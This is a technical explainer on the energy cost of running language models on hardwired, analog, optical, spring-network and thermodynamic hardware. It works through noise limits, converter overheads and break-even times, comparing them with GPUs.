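Defects cause more trouble for hardwired chips than for GPUs. GPU makers switch off faulty cores and sell the rest of the chip, but doing that to a hardwired chip would remove part of its model. A single wrong weight among 8 billion probably wouldn't matter, but a broken adder or shared wire would spoil the results of thousands of multiplications. Liu and colleagues, whose design has no spare circuits yet, plan to test each chip and its memory as a module before assembling the system.

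Their 16 chips also can't substitute for one another. If each wafer carries one design, the smallest production run is 16 wafers, which take 34 megawatt-hours to make and yield enough good chips for about 26 systems. Compared with B200s on SemiAnalysis' workload, the HNLPU saves about 14 mJ per token, or 3.5 kilowatts at full output. If the owner uses all 26 systems, each breaks even on energy in about 15 days. If the owner needs only one system and discards the other chips, breaking even takes 13 months, longer than the year between updates.

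### How long people use a model

Wright and colleagues expect manufacturers to release fixed hardware at the same yearly pace as new models. The Next Platform says that the time between major releases is getting longer, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December.

The release schedule matters less than how long people keep using the old models, which is often more than a year. Anthropic offered Claude 3 Opus from March 2024 to January 2026 (22 months), but retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet after 12. The Next Platform points to the complaints when OpenAI moved its users to GPT-5. OpenAI then brought back GPT-4o for paying users and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026, 21 months after its release. Open models can last longer, because no single company can withdraw them. According to The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, Cerebras was still selling access to Llama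 3.1 8B in February 2026, 19 months after Meta released it.

A model may still be available but little used, because most users move on when something better appears. The chip then moves towards the lower rows of the table. The customer also loses time at the start. According to 凤凰网's sources, AMD may let customers test a model on its GPUs before moving it to Taalas chips. If the trial took three months and the chips another two, a model with a 12-month life would have seven months left on the hardwired chip. That is ample time to recover the energy of making the chip, even at 20% use, but much less time to recover its price.

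Competition between developers is the main argument against fixed chips. Tensordyne, which sells a rival type of chip, expects models to keep growing because size still correlates strongly with capability. A better model of the same size needs only new masks, but a larger one needs more chips, and a new network structure may need a new design.

### What adapters can change

LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that correct a fixed model, offer a partial remedy. LoRA leaves a matrix with n rows and m columns unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, which together contain r × (n + m) numbers. The rank, r, is a small number such as 16. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% of the original.

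Rank-16 adapters on every matrix in the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B would add about 42 million numbers, 0.5% of the model's weights. They would take as much memory as 640 tokens of KV cache. HC1 has room for at most about 7,000 tokens at 16 bits per number, so the adapters would use at least 9% of the possible context. The extra arithmetic is small, but it needs general multipliers.

Adapters are good at changing a model's style or output format and at specialising it for a task. They can't make the network larger, and they are poor at raising an old model to the level of a much better one. The owner can supply new facts in the prompt instead, but this lengthens the context, and hardwired chips have little memory for it. Wright and colleagues suggest adding a programmable section beside the fixed one, which could also correct for differences between the trained model and the manufactured chip.

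### Phones and robots

Wright and colleagues also propose fixed hardware for battery-powered devices, which can currently run only much smaller models than data centres. A phone serves one person, so every token takes the full 0.64 joules needed to read 8 billion 4-bit weights from memory at 20 pJ per bit. A hardwired chip would save nearly all of that energy.

Hardwiring a phone's model would save a lot of energy per token, but a phone generates few tokens. At 20,000 tokens a day, it would save 3.6 watt-hours a day, perhaps a quarter of the phone's battery, and would take about 60 years to save the 80 kWh needed to make an HC1-sized chip. Total energy use would therefore rise, so the reasons to hardwire a phone's model would be battery life, speed or privacy. The owner would also have to keep the same model until the next phone, apart from whatever an adapter could change.

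A robot that ran the same model continuously at 50 tokens a second would break even in about 100 days. Its model might also stay useful longer if the robot repeated the same tasks for years.

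## Multiplying with currents and light, where noise sets the price

Every large hardwired chip described so far multiplies exact binary numbers. A chip can also multiply by letting a voltage drive a current through a resistor or by sending a beam of light through a filter. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) defines analog computers as machines that encode values in the size of physical quantities, such as voltages, and connect parts that each perform one mathematical operation on them. An analog multiplication leaves no intermediate bits to erase, so noise, not the Landauer limit, sets its minimum energy. Noise makes the answer slightly different each time, and a more precise answer takes more energy.

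### Ohm's law as a multiplier

A resistor grid has one wire for each input, one for each output, and a resistor at every crossing. Each resistor's conductance, the current it passes per volt, represents a weight. The chip puts each activation on an input wire as a voltage. By Ohm's law, the current through a resistor is the voltage times the conductance, so each resistor multiplies an activation by a weight. By Kirchhoff's law, the currents flowing into an output wire add up, so the wire sums the products. For example, if two activations are 0.2 and 0.1 volts and their weights are 3 and 5 microamperes per volt, the resistors send 0.6 and 0.5 microamperes into the output wire, which carries 1.1 microamperes. Conductance can't be negative, so designers often give each weight two resistors and subtract one current from the other.

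In most analog chips the resistors are rewritable memory cells. Phase-change memory stores a weight in the structure of a small piece of material, and a memristor's resistance changes when it receives a strong enough pulse. Other chips keep the weights in SRAM and add up charges on capacitors instead of currents.

Analog multiplication and hardwiring are separate choices. Taalas's HC1 has hardwired weights but is fully digital, according to Bajic, while most analog chips can load new weights. Analog multiplication is less exact than digital. A resistor meant to have a conductance of 3 might have 2.9, and its current also fluctuates, while a digital circuit with a weight of 3 always multiplies by exactly 3.

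### The energy of a precise sum

Heat jostles the electrons in a resistor, so its current fluctuates even at a constant voltage. Suppose that many resistors feed one output wire, that their conductances add up to G, and that every input is at voltage V. The wire carries a current of GV, and over a time t the resistors turn GV²t of energy into heat. Averaged over the same time, the fluctuations have a variance of 2kTG/t. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the square of the signal divided by this variance:

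SNR = (GV)² / (2kTG/t) = GV²t / 2kT

Rearranging gives the energy:

energy per output = 2kT × SNR

The number of resistors doesn't appear in the result, so a wire that adds up a thousand products needs no more energy than one that adds up ten, as long as it carries its full current.

Rounding a number to B bits divides its range into 2^B steps, and the variance of the rounding error is one-twelfth of the square of the step size. If the thermal noise may be as large as the rounding error, B bits of precision require an SNR of 12 × 4^B. Each extra bit halves the step, which cuts the permitted noise variance to a quarter and quadruples the energy. This is the engineers' rule of 6 decibels per bit, which *Efficient Matrix Multiplication* (2020) cites from standard textbooks.

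The table compares the result with Ho and colleagues' limit for digital CMOS, using their assumption that digital energy grows with the square of the number of bits.

| Precision | Thermal minimum per output | Per weight, with 1,000 inputs | Digital CMOS limit per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 25 aJ | 0.025 aJ | 0.43 fJ |
| 8 bits | 6.5 fJ | 6.5 aJ | 1.7 fJ |
| 12 bits | 1.7 pJ | 1.7 fJ | 3.9 fJ |
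| 16 bits | 430 pJ | 430 fJ | 6.8 fJ |

The analog figures are too optimistic because positive and negative products mostly cancel in a real network, so the output wire rarely carries its full current. Chen, Stouraiti and Verma (2026) point out in *SMART-AIMC* that the typical sum of h products grows with the square root of h, while the largest possible sum grows with h itself. With 1,000 inputs, a typical sum fills about 1/32 of the range, which wastes five bits. Getting 8 good bits in a typical sum therefore takes 1,000 times as much energy, or 6.5 fJ per weight, nearly four times the digital limit. At 4 bits, the same correction gives 25 aJ per weight, one-seventeenth of the digital limit. Analog and digital need the same energy at about 7 bits.

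*Exploiting Inherent Error-Resiliency of Neuromorphic Computing to achieve Extreme Energy-Efficiency* (2018) reports a similar result from a comparison of real circuits. A 3-bit analog multiplier used less energy than a digital one at every speed. An 8-bit analog multiplier, at about 0.9 pJ, used less energy only below 1 megahertz, where leakage makes digital circuits inefficient.

Using more energy doesn't always make an analog circuit more precise. *Fundamental Limits on Energy-Delay-Accuracy of In-memory Architectures in Inference Applications* (2020) shows that the voltage range and area of an SRAM array limit its SNR. In one common design, which adds up charge on a shared wire, newer manufacturing processes lower that limit, whereas digital circuits usually gain from smaller transistors. Memory cells also add noise, including slow drifts and random jumps in conductance, as *Dynamic Precision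 Analog Computing for Neural Networks* (2021) describes.

### Why converters often dominate

The rest of the computer is digital, so a resistor grid needs a converter on every input wire to turn a number into a voltage, and converters on the output wires to turn currents back into numbers. The output converters use more energy than the input ones. Once noise limits a converter, each extra bit quadruples its energy too. Converters take up to 60% of the energy in leading analog chips, according to *Compute SNR-Optimal Analog-to-Digital Converters for Analog In-Memory Computing* (Kavishwar and Shanbhag, 2025). *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (2026) cites an analysis of a well-known design called ISAAC, in which all the circuits around the grid use about half of the energy.

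A grid with more wires spreads this energy over more weights:

energy per weight = (energy per input conversion ÷ number of outputs) + (energy per output conversion ÷ number of inputs)

A matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights needs a million multiplications but only 1,000 input and 1,000 output conversions. *Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks based on Photoelectric Multiplication* (Hamerly, Bernstein and colleagues, 2018) puts the energy of good output converters at a few picojoules per sample. If an input conversion takes 1 pJ and an output conversion 3 pJ, the conversions take 4 nanojoules (nJ) in total, or 4 fJ per weight.

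The total is higher with 8-bit numbers. Chen and colleagues split each 8-bit weight and activation into two 4-bit halves because a single analog sum isn't precise enough. This gives four partial sums per output. Their grids have 512 rows, so 1,000 inputs take two grids, and every output needs eight conversions instead of one.

| Contribution, for 1,000 × 1,000 weights | Whole matrix | Per weight |
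|---|---|---|
| Thermal minimum, 8 bits of the full range | 6.5 pJ | 6.5 aJ |
| Thermal minimum, 8 good bits of a typical sum | 6.5 nJ | 6.5 fJ |
| Conversions, one per input and output | 4 nJ | 4 fJ |
| Conversions, with 4-bit halves and 512-row grids | 26 nJ | 26 fJ |
| Digital arithmetic, NVIDIA's Rubin at its 8-bit peak | 200 nJ | 200 fJ |

The conversions use about an eighth as much energy as the digital chip. The real gap is smaller, because the Rubin figure covers the whole chip, while the analog figures leave out memory, control and the wiring between grids.

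Better use of the converter's range can save some of this energy. A converter wastes steps if it covers values that the sum almost never takes. Kavishwar and Shanbhag matched the steps to the values that a sum of 256 one-bit products can actually have. In their simulation of a 28-nanometre circuit, the converter needed three bits fewer than with earlier methods and the result was more accurate. Where noise limits the converter, removing three bits can cut its energy use by a factor of up to 64.

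### Analog memory chips

Chip designers usually give efficiency in trillions of operations a second per watt (TOPS/W). If a MAC counts as two operations, the energy per MAC in picojoules is 2 divided by this number. Some designers count a MAC as one operation, which would halve the energies below. *RRAM-Based Neuromorphic Devices for Artificial-Intelligence Hardware*, a review, lists four energies that papers often confuse: writing a cell, reading it, performing a MAC in the grid, and running the whole system.

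The best efficiency figures come from grids measured without the rest of a computer. *A 33.6-136.2 TOPS/W Nonlinear Analog Computing-In-Memory Macro* (2025) describes a 65-nanometre chip that recognises 12 spoken keywords with 92.0% accuracy and reached 33.6 to 136.2 TOPS/W, depending on its settings. A 28-nanometre test chip in *MIX-ACIM* reached 41 TOPS/W with 8-bit inputs and weights.

SK hynix, a memory maker, and the start-up TetraMem built a more complete processor with memristors. Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix and TetraMem collaborate on experimental chip to bolster energy efficiency* reports 21.3 TOPS/W at 100 megahertz and 11.9 TOPS/W at 400 megahertz. The chip was as accurate as the same 4-bit model run in software. An older system of five phase-change chips held a speech model with 45 million weights and reached at most 12.4 TOPS/W, according to *Advanced Design for High-Performance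 and AI Chips*.

| Chip | Evidence | Precision | Energy per MAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword chip, 65 nm | Measured, analog array | Weights of up to 5 bits | 15 to 60 fJ |
| *MIX-ACIM*, 28 nm | Measured, test chip | 8 bits | 49 fJ |
| SK hynix and TetraMem, 65 nm | Measured, processor | 4 bits | 94 to 168 fJ |
| Phase-change speech chips | Measured, best chip | Analog weights | 161 fJ |
| Chen and colleagues' analog design | Simulated, with memory and wiring | 8 bits | 118 fJ |
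| Chen and colleagues' digital baseline | Simulated, with memory and wiring | 8 bits | 826 fJ |
| NVIDIA's Rubin | Rated peak, whole chip | 8 bits | 206 fJ |
| NVIDIA's Rubin | Rated peak, whole chip | 4 bits | 103 fJ |

At 4 bits, the memristor processor uses about as much energy per MAC as Rubin, a leading GPU, does at its peak. That is impressive for a chip made on a 65-nanometre process. But its neural unit performs only 0.254 trillion operations a second, so matching one Rubin's throughput would take about 140,000 such units.

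The efficiency of a single design depends heavily on its precision. In a simulation of a 65-nanometre circuit, *A Reconfigurable Computing In-Memory Macro with Charge-sharing-based Weighted Accumulator* (2026) reports 1,023 TOPS/W with 1-bit inputs, 2-bit weights and 1-bit outputs, but 8.4 TOPS/W, 122 times less, with 7-bit inputs, 4-bit weights and 7-bit outputs. When the paper simulates a complete system, buffers and the wiring between grids dominate.

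Comparisons with GPUs need the same caution here as with hardwired chips. *Memristive In‐Memory Object Detection with 128 Mb C‐Doped Ge2Sb2Te5 PCM Chip* claims 4,180 times the energy efficiency of GPU implementations. An H100 at its 8-bit peak uses 0.7 pJ per MAC, so a chip 4,180 times as efficient would use 0.17 fJ. Even the simulated circuit with 1-bit inputs needs about 2 fJ, so the GPUs in the comparison were probably running far below their peak efficiency.

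Chen and colleagues' simulation is more useful for language models because it includes memory, wiring and leakage. They modelled Llama 2 7B and let each group of outputs use either a 9-bit or a 12-bit converter. Their method estimates which outputs affect the model's answers most and assigns those to 12 bits. With 80% of the computation at 12 bits, the analog design used one-seventh of the digital baseline's energy, and the model's average score on seven tests fell only from 66.6% to 65.8%. Another configuration cut the analog design's energy by a further 26%, but the score dropped to 59.9%.

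The baseline favors the analog design because both use 28-nanometre digital circuits, which are several generations old. Rubin's rated peak at 8 bits is only 1.7 times the simulated analog figure. Chen and Verma also work at EnCharge AI, which develops analog chips.

The simulated figure also covers only multiplication by weights. Attention multiplies activations by each other, and these change with every token, so Chen and colleagues leave it to digital circuits. *MXFormer* (2026), a design that stores analog weights in transistors, does the same. Xu and colleagues warn that the digital circuits can use most of the energy in such mixed systems.

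In the earlier example, Llama 3.1 8B with a 2,000-token context, arithmetic on the weights took 8 mJ per token at 1 pJ per MAC. It would take 0.9 mJ at 118 fJ per MAC. If the chip kept its KV cache in SRAM, the total would fall from 8.9 to 1.8 mJ, or 0.22 pJ per weight used. With digital arithmetic at Rubin's 8-bit peak, the total would be 2.5 mJ, so the analog grid would use 28% less energy. If the cache stayed in HBM, reading it would take over 10 mJ with either kind of arithmetic.

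### Counting photons

Light can multiply in much the same way. The brightness of a beam represents an activation, and the transparency of a pixel in its path represents a weight, so the brightness of the light that gets through represents their product. The light travels without charging wires, and a lens focuses many beams onto one detector, which adds them up.

Hamerly and colleagues explain why noise limits light differently from electrical signals. The energy of an electrical signal comes in steps so much smaller than kT that thermal noise hides them. A photon of the infrared light they assume carries about 31 kT, so thermal noise hardly matters. The limit comes from shot noise, which is caused by the random arrival of photons. If a detector receives n photons on average, the count typically varies by about √n, which gives an SNR of n.

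An 8-bit result by the same standard as before takes 12 × 4^8, or about 786,000, photons. That is 0.1 pJ of infrared light, about 15 times the thermal minimum for a resistor grid, so currents need less energy if noise is the only limit. But light can cross a large matrix without heating a wire, so an optical system can add up many more products at once.

Neural networks can also work with far fewer photons than an 8-bit result needs. Hamerly and colleagues simulated networks that recognise handwritten digits and added shot noise to every layer. A network with 1,000 neurons per inner layer stayed close to its normal accuracy with 0.5 to 1 photon per MAC, or 0.05 to 0.1 aJ. A network with 100 neurons per inner layer needed 5 to 10 photons per MAC. AlexNet, a larger network that classifies photographs, needed about 20, or 3 aJ.

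They point out that 0.05 aJ is below the Landauer limit for a digital MAC, which they estimate at 3 aJ. But that estimate assumes a 32-bit multiplication with 1,000 gates that each erase one bit. A sum of 1,000 products with one photon each has a precision of only about 3 bits. A standard 4-bit multiplier has 28 gates and adders, and if each erased one bit, the limit would be 0.08 aJ. At similar precision, the optical and digital minimums are about the same.

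*An optical neural network using less than 1 photon per multiplication* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) tested these ideas experimentally. A smartphone screen supplied the light, and the pixels of a liquid-crystal modulator set the weights. The setup performed 505,521 multiplications in one pass. At 0.001 photons per multiplication, about 500 photons reached the detector, and the error of the sum was about 6%. At 2 photons or more per multiplication, the error fell to 0.2%.

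They then ran a small digit-recognition network with 89,400 weights. Light did the multiplications, and a digital computer applied the nonlinear functions between layers. With 3.2 photons per multiplication, the network classified about 99% of images correctly, as it did on a digital computer. With 0.64 photons, it got more than 90% right. They used only 130 test images, so the percentages are rough.

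The 0.64 photons amount to 0.24 aJ, but this counts only the light that reached the detector. It excludes the light lost when Wang and colleagues dimmed a brighter source to get such weak beams, and the energy used by the screen, the modulator, the detector's electronics and the computer. They project that a well-designed system could use 0.1 fJ per multiplication in total, about 400 times the energy of the light at the detector.

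| Work | Light per multiplication | Total per multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Hamerly and colleagues, 1,000 neurons per layer | 0.05 to 0.1 aJ, simulated | A few fJ, estimated for near-term parts |
| Wang and colleagues, 90% accuracy | 0.24 aJ, measured | 0.1 fJ, projected |
| Wang and colleagues, 99% accuracy | 1.2 aJ, measured | 0.1 fJ, projected |

Later experiments have used even less light. In 2025 the same Cornell group published a network that uses a few photons for each activation. Each activation sums several hundred inputs, so that is roughly a hundredth of a photon per multiplication. *All-Optical Neural Network by First-Photon Detection* (2026) continues in this direction. But light was already a tiny share of the total energy, so reducing it saves almost nothing unless the electronics also improve.

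Microsoft's analog optical computer, described in *Nature* in 2025, is designed to reduce the electronics. Small LEDs provide the activations, a modulator holds the weights, and analog circuits apply the nonlinear function and send the result straight back to the LEDs. The signal goes round this loop many times before the machine converts it to digital, so many multiplications share each conversion. The researchers project about 2 fJ per operation for a larger machine, including both the electronics and the light. The prototype is too small to test that figure. The method also needs a network that repeats the same layer until its output settles, which ordinary language models don't do.

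### What fixed weights would change

Rewritable analog weights are hard to write accurately. Some cells need a higher voltage for writing than for reading, and the chip may have to check and correct each write. Conventional analog memories usually hold fewer than 6 bits, according to *Continuous Kinetic Model of Counterion-Mediated Redox Switching in 14-Bit Molecular Memristors* (2026). The SK hynix and TetraMem chip uses a second group of cells to compensate for errors in the first. Resistors fixed at the factory would need no circuits for writing, checking or compensating for errors, and they would not need rewriting when their values drifted.

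Fixed weights would also save the energy of loading them. The grids in Chen and colleagues' design hold about 2 million weights at a time, so the chip has to load the rest of the model from HBM, at about 32 pJ per 8-bit weight. Their simulation processes a 2,048-token prompt, which spreads the energy of each load over 2,048 tokens, or about 16 fJ per weight for each token. During a reply to a single user, each load would serve only one token, and the 32 pJ would be about 270 times the energy of the multiplication.

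Rewritable grids are small, too. Wright and colleagues report that the largest single arrays store about a million weights, and that no chip made of such arrays stores 100 million. Llama 3.1 8B would need at least 80 such chips. The gap between rewritable and fixed weights is even larger for light. The biggest commercial modulators have about 10 million pixels, while a fixed pattern on one 300-millimetre wafer could encode more than a trillion weights.

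The drawback is that nobody can correct a fixed resistor made with the wrong value. The programmable section that Wright and colleagues propose could compensate, after some training. If all the chips had the same errors, one round of training would work for all of them. Otherwise each chip would need its own.

A larger grid would spread the converters' energy over more weights, but its wires would waste more. Suppose that a grid has N inputs and N outputs, and that every resistor passes the same current i. An output wire collects current along its length, so its tenth segment carries 10i and its last one carries Ni. The heat in each segment is the square of its current times its resistance r. Added up over the whole wire, this is about N³i²r/3, and the N output wires together lose N⁴i²r/3. The input wires lose as much again. The resistors themselves, with resistance R, use only N²i²R:

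wire loss ÷ energy in the resistors = 2rN² / 3R

If each wire segment has a resistance of 1 ohm and each resistor 1 megohm, the wires of a 1,000 by 1,000 grid lose two-thirds as much energy as the resistors use. In a 10,000 by 10,000 grid, the wires lose 67 times as much as the resistors use. The voltage also drops along the wires, so distant resistors pass too little current and the sums come out wrong. Wire resistance can be the main source of error in real memristor grids, according to *Harnessing Intrinsic Noise in Memristor Hopfield Neural Networks for Combinatorial Optimization* (2019).

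Wright and colleagues calculated how the energy of large fixed grids grows with N under different assumptions about wire resistance and capacitance. Their results ranged from growth proportional to N to growth proportional to N⁴. They expect wire losses to dominate in most or all very large grids and the N⁴ figure to apply, and they left resistor grids out of their main comparison.

Higher resistances reduce the losses. At 100 megohms, the wires of the 10,000 by 10,000 grid would again lose only two-thirds as much energy as the resistors use. But the currents would be 100 times smaller, so the grid would need 100 times as long to collect the energy that lifts each sum above the thermal noise. Splitting the matrix into smaller grids avoids the delay but needs more converters. For now, this trade-off favours grids of about 512 rows, the size Chen and colleagues chose, in which the converters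 use more energy than any other part.

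## Letting a physical system compute the whole network

In analog chips, the converters after every matrix often use more energy than the multiplications. A physical system that passed its signals straight from one layer to the next would need converters only at its input and output. Tkachenko calculated a minimum of about 10^-14 joules per token for such a system running a model with 65 billion weights. This is 600,000 times less than the 6 nanojoules or so per token that his count of bit erasures gave for an ordinary digital machine running the same model.

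### A network made of springs

Tkachenko treats each activation as the position of a small movable part. A spring pulls the part towards the value that the network's formula gives for it. Suppose that an output should be 3 times its input, with a lever supplying the factor of 3. The energy of the spring is

energy = ½κ × (output − 3 × input)²

where κ is the spring's stiffness. If the input is 2, the energy is zero only when the output is 6. Moving the input to 4 stretches the spring, which pulls the output along until it reaches 12. The mechanism multiplies by 3 without a multiplier circuit.

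A whole network has one spring per activation, and its total energy is the sum of the springs' energies. The target value for each activation is computed using the weights, additions and nonlinear function of its layer. For any input, only one set of activations brings every spring's energy to zero, and it is the same set a digital computer would calculate. To run the network, one holds the input parts in place and lets the others settle.

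If the input changes very slowly, the springs hardly stretch, so the change should take almost no work. But thermal motion keeps every spring slightly stretched, so the work has to be calculated from the free energy, which takes this motion into account. The least work needed to move a system from one state to another equals the difference in free energy between them. Tkachenko proves that his network has the same free energy for every input, because in terms of how far each spring stretches, it is always the same collection of independent springs. Infinitely slow inference therefore needs no work.

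### Why a single stable state escapes Landauer's limit

The bead in the Lyon experiment could start in either of two wells, so resetting it erased the record of which well it had started in and released heat however slowly the reset ran. A bead in a single well has no such record to lose. Moving the well slowly carries the bead along, and moving the well slowly back returns any work that the first move took.

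Landauer's limit applies to memory built from long-lived alternative states, and digital chips store every intermediate result in bits of that kind. The spring network has no such states, because it has a single well for each input. Its state depends only on the current input, which is stored outside the network, so losing all trace of the previous input isn't erasure. The outside memory does consist of bits, but the minimum heat from clearing the 17 or so that identify one token is about 5 × 10^-20 joules, far less than the 10^-14 joules it takes to run the network at a useful speed.

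### The energy of running at a useful speed

Friction makes faster inference cost energy. If a part's speed is proportional to the force on it, as for a bead in water, moving it a distance x in a time τ takes a force of x/(μτ), where μ is the speed per unit of force. Force times distance gives the heat:

heat = x² / (μτ)

The distance can't be arbitrarily small, because thermal motion shakes each part. A spring of stiffness κ lets its part wander with a variance of kT/κ. To make the answer readable, x² must exceed this variance by some factor Γ, a signal-to-noise ratio. Substituting x² = Γ × kT/κ gives

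heat per part = Γ × kT × τ₀/τ

where τ₀ = 1/(μκ) is the time in which one spring settles. A part that moves within its own settling time, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 10, therefore releases about 10 kT.

A deep network settles more slowly than a single spring. Each spring pulls on the layer before it as well as the layer after it, so a change in the input spreads like a random walk and takes about L² settling times to cross L layers. For a network whose widest layer has d activations, Tkachenko's minimum is

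energy per inference = d × kT × Γ × L²τ₀/τ

Changing the input faster than the network can settle gives wrong answers, so the shortest useful τ is the settling time of the whole network. Tkachenko argues that stronger connections between layers raise Γ and lengthen the settling time in the same proportion. Γ then cancels, leaving an energy of about kT for each activation in the widest layer.

For the model with 65 billion weights, he takes d as roughly a million. This gives a minimum of 4 × 10^-15 joules, or 4 × 10^-14 if Γ is 10 and doesn't cancel, so 10^-14 is a rough middle value. A million looks high, because the widest layer of a model that size has only about 20,000 activations, which would make the minimum around 10^-16 joules.

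At 10^-14 joules per token, the network uses 1.5 × 10^-25 joules per weight, about 1/27,000 of kT. The energy per weight can be this small because the weights are fixed links and only the activations release heat. Similarly, the thermal minimum of a resistor grid doesn't depend on how many resistors feed an output wire.

The fastest useful speed may still be slow. A network with 80 layers and a Γ of 10 needs about 64,000 spring settling times. The electronic circuits built for this kind of computing settle in about a microsecond, according to Whitelam (2025), *Generative thermodynamic computing*. That would allow about 16 tokens a second. Superconducting circuits settle in about a nanosecond, but they need deep cooling.

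### Tkachenko's simulation and what his minimum leaves out

Tkachenko simulated a small spring network that recognises handwritten digits from 64 pixels, with 20 activations in its middle layer and 10 outputs, one per digit. He changed the input from one test image to the next at various speeds and calculated the total work. For slow changes, the work fell in proportion to 1/τ, where τ is the duration of the change, and came within 4% of the minimum set by friction. The simpler formula with kT gave a figure about half as large.

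Very fast changes also took little work, but accuracy dropped to chance because the parts hadn't reached their new positions. Tkachenko then added thermal noise. Across four speeds and seven temperatures, accuracy rose from chance to its normal level at about the point where the work exceeded the thermal minimum. The simulated parts obeyed the same equations as the theory, so the agreement confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that anyone could build such a network.

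Tkachenko's minimum leaves out operations that a language model needs, including attention, which multiplies activations by each other, and normalisation, which rescales a whole list of activations at once. Attention also needs a KV cache, in which Llama 3.1 8B stores about a million bits per token. Erasing those bits at the Landauer limit would release 3 × 10^-15 joules, which is already close to his minimum for a much larger model.

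The minimum also excludes data conversion and the physical links between layers. A good output converter uses a few picojoules to read a single number, hundreds of times the 10^-14 joule minimum for the whole network. Connecting two layers of 20,000 activations takes 400 million links, and in a resistor grid of that size the wires would waste far more energy than the resistors.

Finally, the minimum leaves out the energy needed to store the weights. The network's free energy depends on neither its weights nor its input, so nothing in the ideal machine would hold the weights in place, and thermal motion would make them drift. A real machine would need some way to keep them fixed. One way is to hardwire them, since a solid structure keeps its shape without using power.

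### A glass tube with a trillion weights

Wright and colleagues use the term physical foundation model for fixed hardware that runs a trained network through its own natural behaviour. Their main example, for which they estimated the energy use, is a glass tube about a millimetre across and a metre long. Small variations in the refractive index, which determines how fast light travels through the glass, encode the weights. Each weight takes up a cube about a micrometre on a side, so a trillion of them fill a cubic centimetre.

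A modulator imprints 10,000 input numbers on a laser pulse. The light scatters and mixes through the tube, and detectors at the far end read 10,000 output numbers. The GPU figures below assume 1 pJ per 8-bit operation and one operation per weight.

| Weights | Size of the tube | Energy per inference, glass | Energy per inference, GPUs | Glass, per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | 1 mm × 1 mm × 1 m | 100 µJ | 1 J | 0.1 fJ |
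| 10^15 | 1 cm × 1 cm × 10 m | 1 mJ | 1 kJ | 1 aJ |
| 10^18 | 10 cm × 10 cm × 100 m | 10 mJ | 1 MJ | 0.01 aJ |

At 0.1 fJ per weight, the trillion-weight tube would use 15,000 times less energy than Taalas's HC1, but only 17 times less than the limit that Ho and colleagues' estimate implies for ordinary 8-bit digital arithmetic. The advantage grows with size because the tube's total energy increases only with the cube root of the number of weights.

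The laser pulse accounts for most of the 100 microjoules. Wright and colleagues allow 100 pJ for each input and output number, which comes to only 2 microjoules for 10,000 numbers each way. But at low brightness, the whole tube acts as a single matrix, because any number of purely linear steps in a row is equivalent to one. A neural network also needs nonlinear steps. The tube gets them from the Kerr effect, in which bright light slightly changes the refractive index of the glass and so alters its own path. The size of the effect is

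phase shift = (2π/wavelength) × n₂ × intensity × length

where n₂ measures how strongly the glass responds, about 10^-20 square metres per watt for silica. In Appendix A, Wright and colleagues require a shift of one full wave. Using the rounded dimensions in the table, this takes a peak power of about 155 megawatts. They report 44 megawatts, which would suit a slightly thinner and longer tube. A pulse lasting a trillionth of a second at 44 megawatts carries 44 microjoules, which they round up to 100.

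The pulse energy therefore depends strongly on the shape of the tube. For a fixed number of weights, it is proportional to the tube's cross-sectional area divided by its length. A tube a tenth as wide and 100 times as long would need one ten-thousandth of the light and could still carry 10,000 separate input signals. Converting the inputs and outputs would then use most of the energy. But the light would have to travel 100 metres through patterned glass.

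### Problems with the glass tube

Nobody has shown that light in such a tube could perform a language model's computation. A transformer applies particular nonlinear functions at particular steps, whereas the Kerr effect acts wherever the light is bright. Other groups have used the nonlinear behaviour of light in optical fibres as a fixed stage in much smaller computations. At 44 megawatts, a beam in plain glass would also focus itself into an extremely bright spot. Wright and colleagues expect the patterned glass to suppress this, but they haven't tested it.

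Attention might be less of a problem than in a hardwired digital chip. Wright and colleagues suggest that the physical process could also handle the products of activations, which would avoid the traffic to and from a KV cache. But a tube without a cache has to receive the earlier text again for every new token. Its 10,000 inputs of 4 bits each can carry 40,000 bits, or about 2,300 tokens of 17 bits each.

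The energy estimate assumes the tube loses little light. If scattering and absorption removed 1% of the light per centimetre, only 37% would reach the end of a metre, and the Kerr effect would weaken along the way. Smaller variations in the glass would scatter less light out of the tube, but each weight would then have less influence on the result. Wright and colleagues expect the tube to need optical amplifiers, which use more energy in a longer tube.

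Making the tube would also be hard. Researchers have stored data in three-dimensional patterns in glass, but never a trained network with a trillion weights. A machine that wrote a million weights a second would take about 12 days to make one tube. One badly placed defect could scatter light across the whole beam and spoil the result.

Training may be the hardest part. No known method converts an existing language model into a pattern in glass, so the designers would have to train the pattern itself by simulating the light passing through it. With ten grid points per wavelength, the simulation would track about 10^15 points at every step, for every training example. Faster approximations exist, but their errors would make the finished tube behave differently from the simulated one.

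Wright and colleagues describe their estimates for conversion and other supporting equipment as rough guesses that may be wrong by more than a factor of ten. They also see promise in patterned semiconductors. Small networks of impurity atoms in silicon have performed logic and simple classification, but they are far smaller than a language model would need.

### Using thermal noise as a resource

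Digital chips use large signals to suppress thermal noise, but some computations need randomness. A language model usually picks its next token at random according to the scores it has calculated. A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, starts from random noise and turns it into a picture in many small steps. Thermodynamic computers get this randomness from heat instead of generating it digitally.

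Whitelam (2025), in *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent*, simulated a thermodynamic computer that recognises handwritten digits. It has 74 fluctuating units and 63,143 adjustable parameters. Heat drives the units towards an answer, which he reads at a set time. He trained the computer to imitate an ordinary neural network, and it identified 92.0% of the test images correctly, compared with 97.3% for that network.

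Whitelam estimates that a physical version would use about 10^5 kT per image, or 4 × 10^-16 joules. The simulated units released about 10^4 kT of heat, and supplying the inputs and connections could add up to about 10^5 kT. The original network performs 26,432 MACs, so at 1 pJ each it uses about 60 million times as much energy as the physical version.

This comparison leaves out the energy used by converters. Using the figures from the analog grid example, 1 picojoule for each of the 784 input pixels and 3 picojoules for each of the 10 outputs, the conversions would take about 0.8 nanojoules. The digital network uses about 26 nanojoules, so the advantage would shrink from a factor of tens of millions to about 32. A larger network would spread the conversions over more computation.

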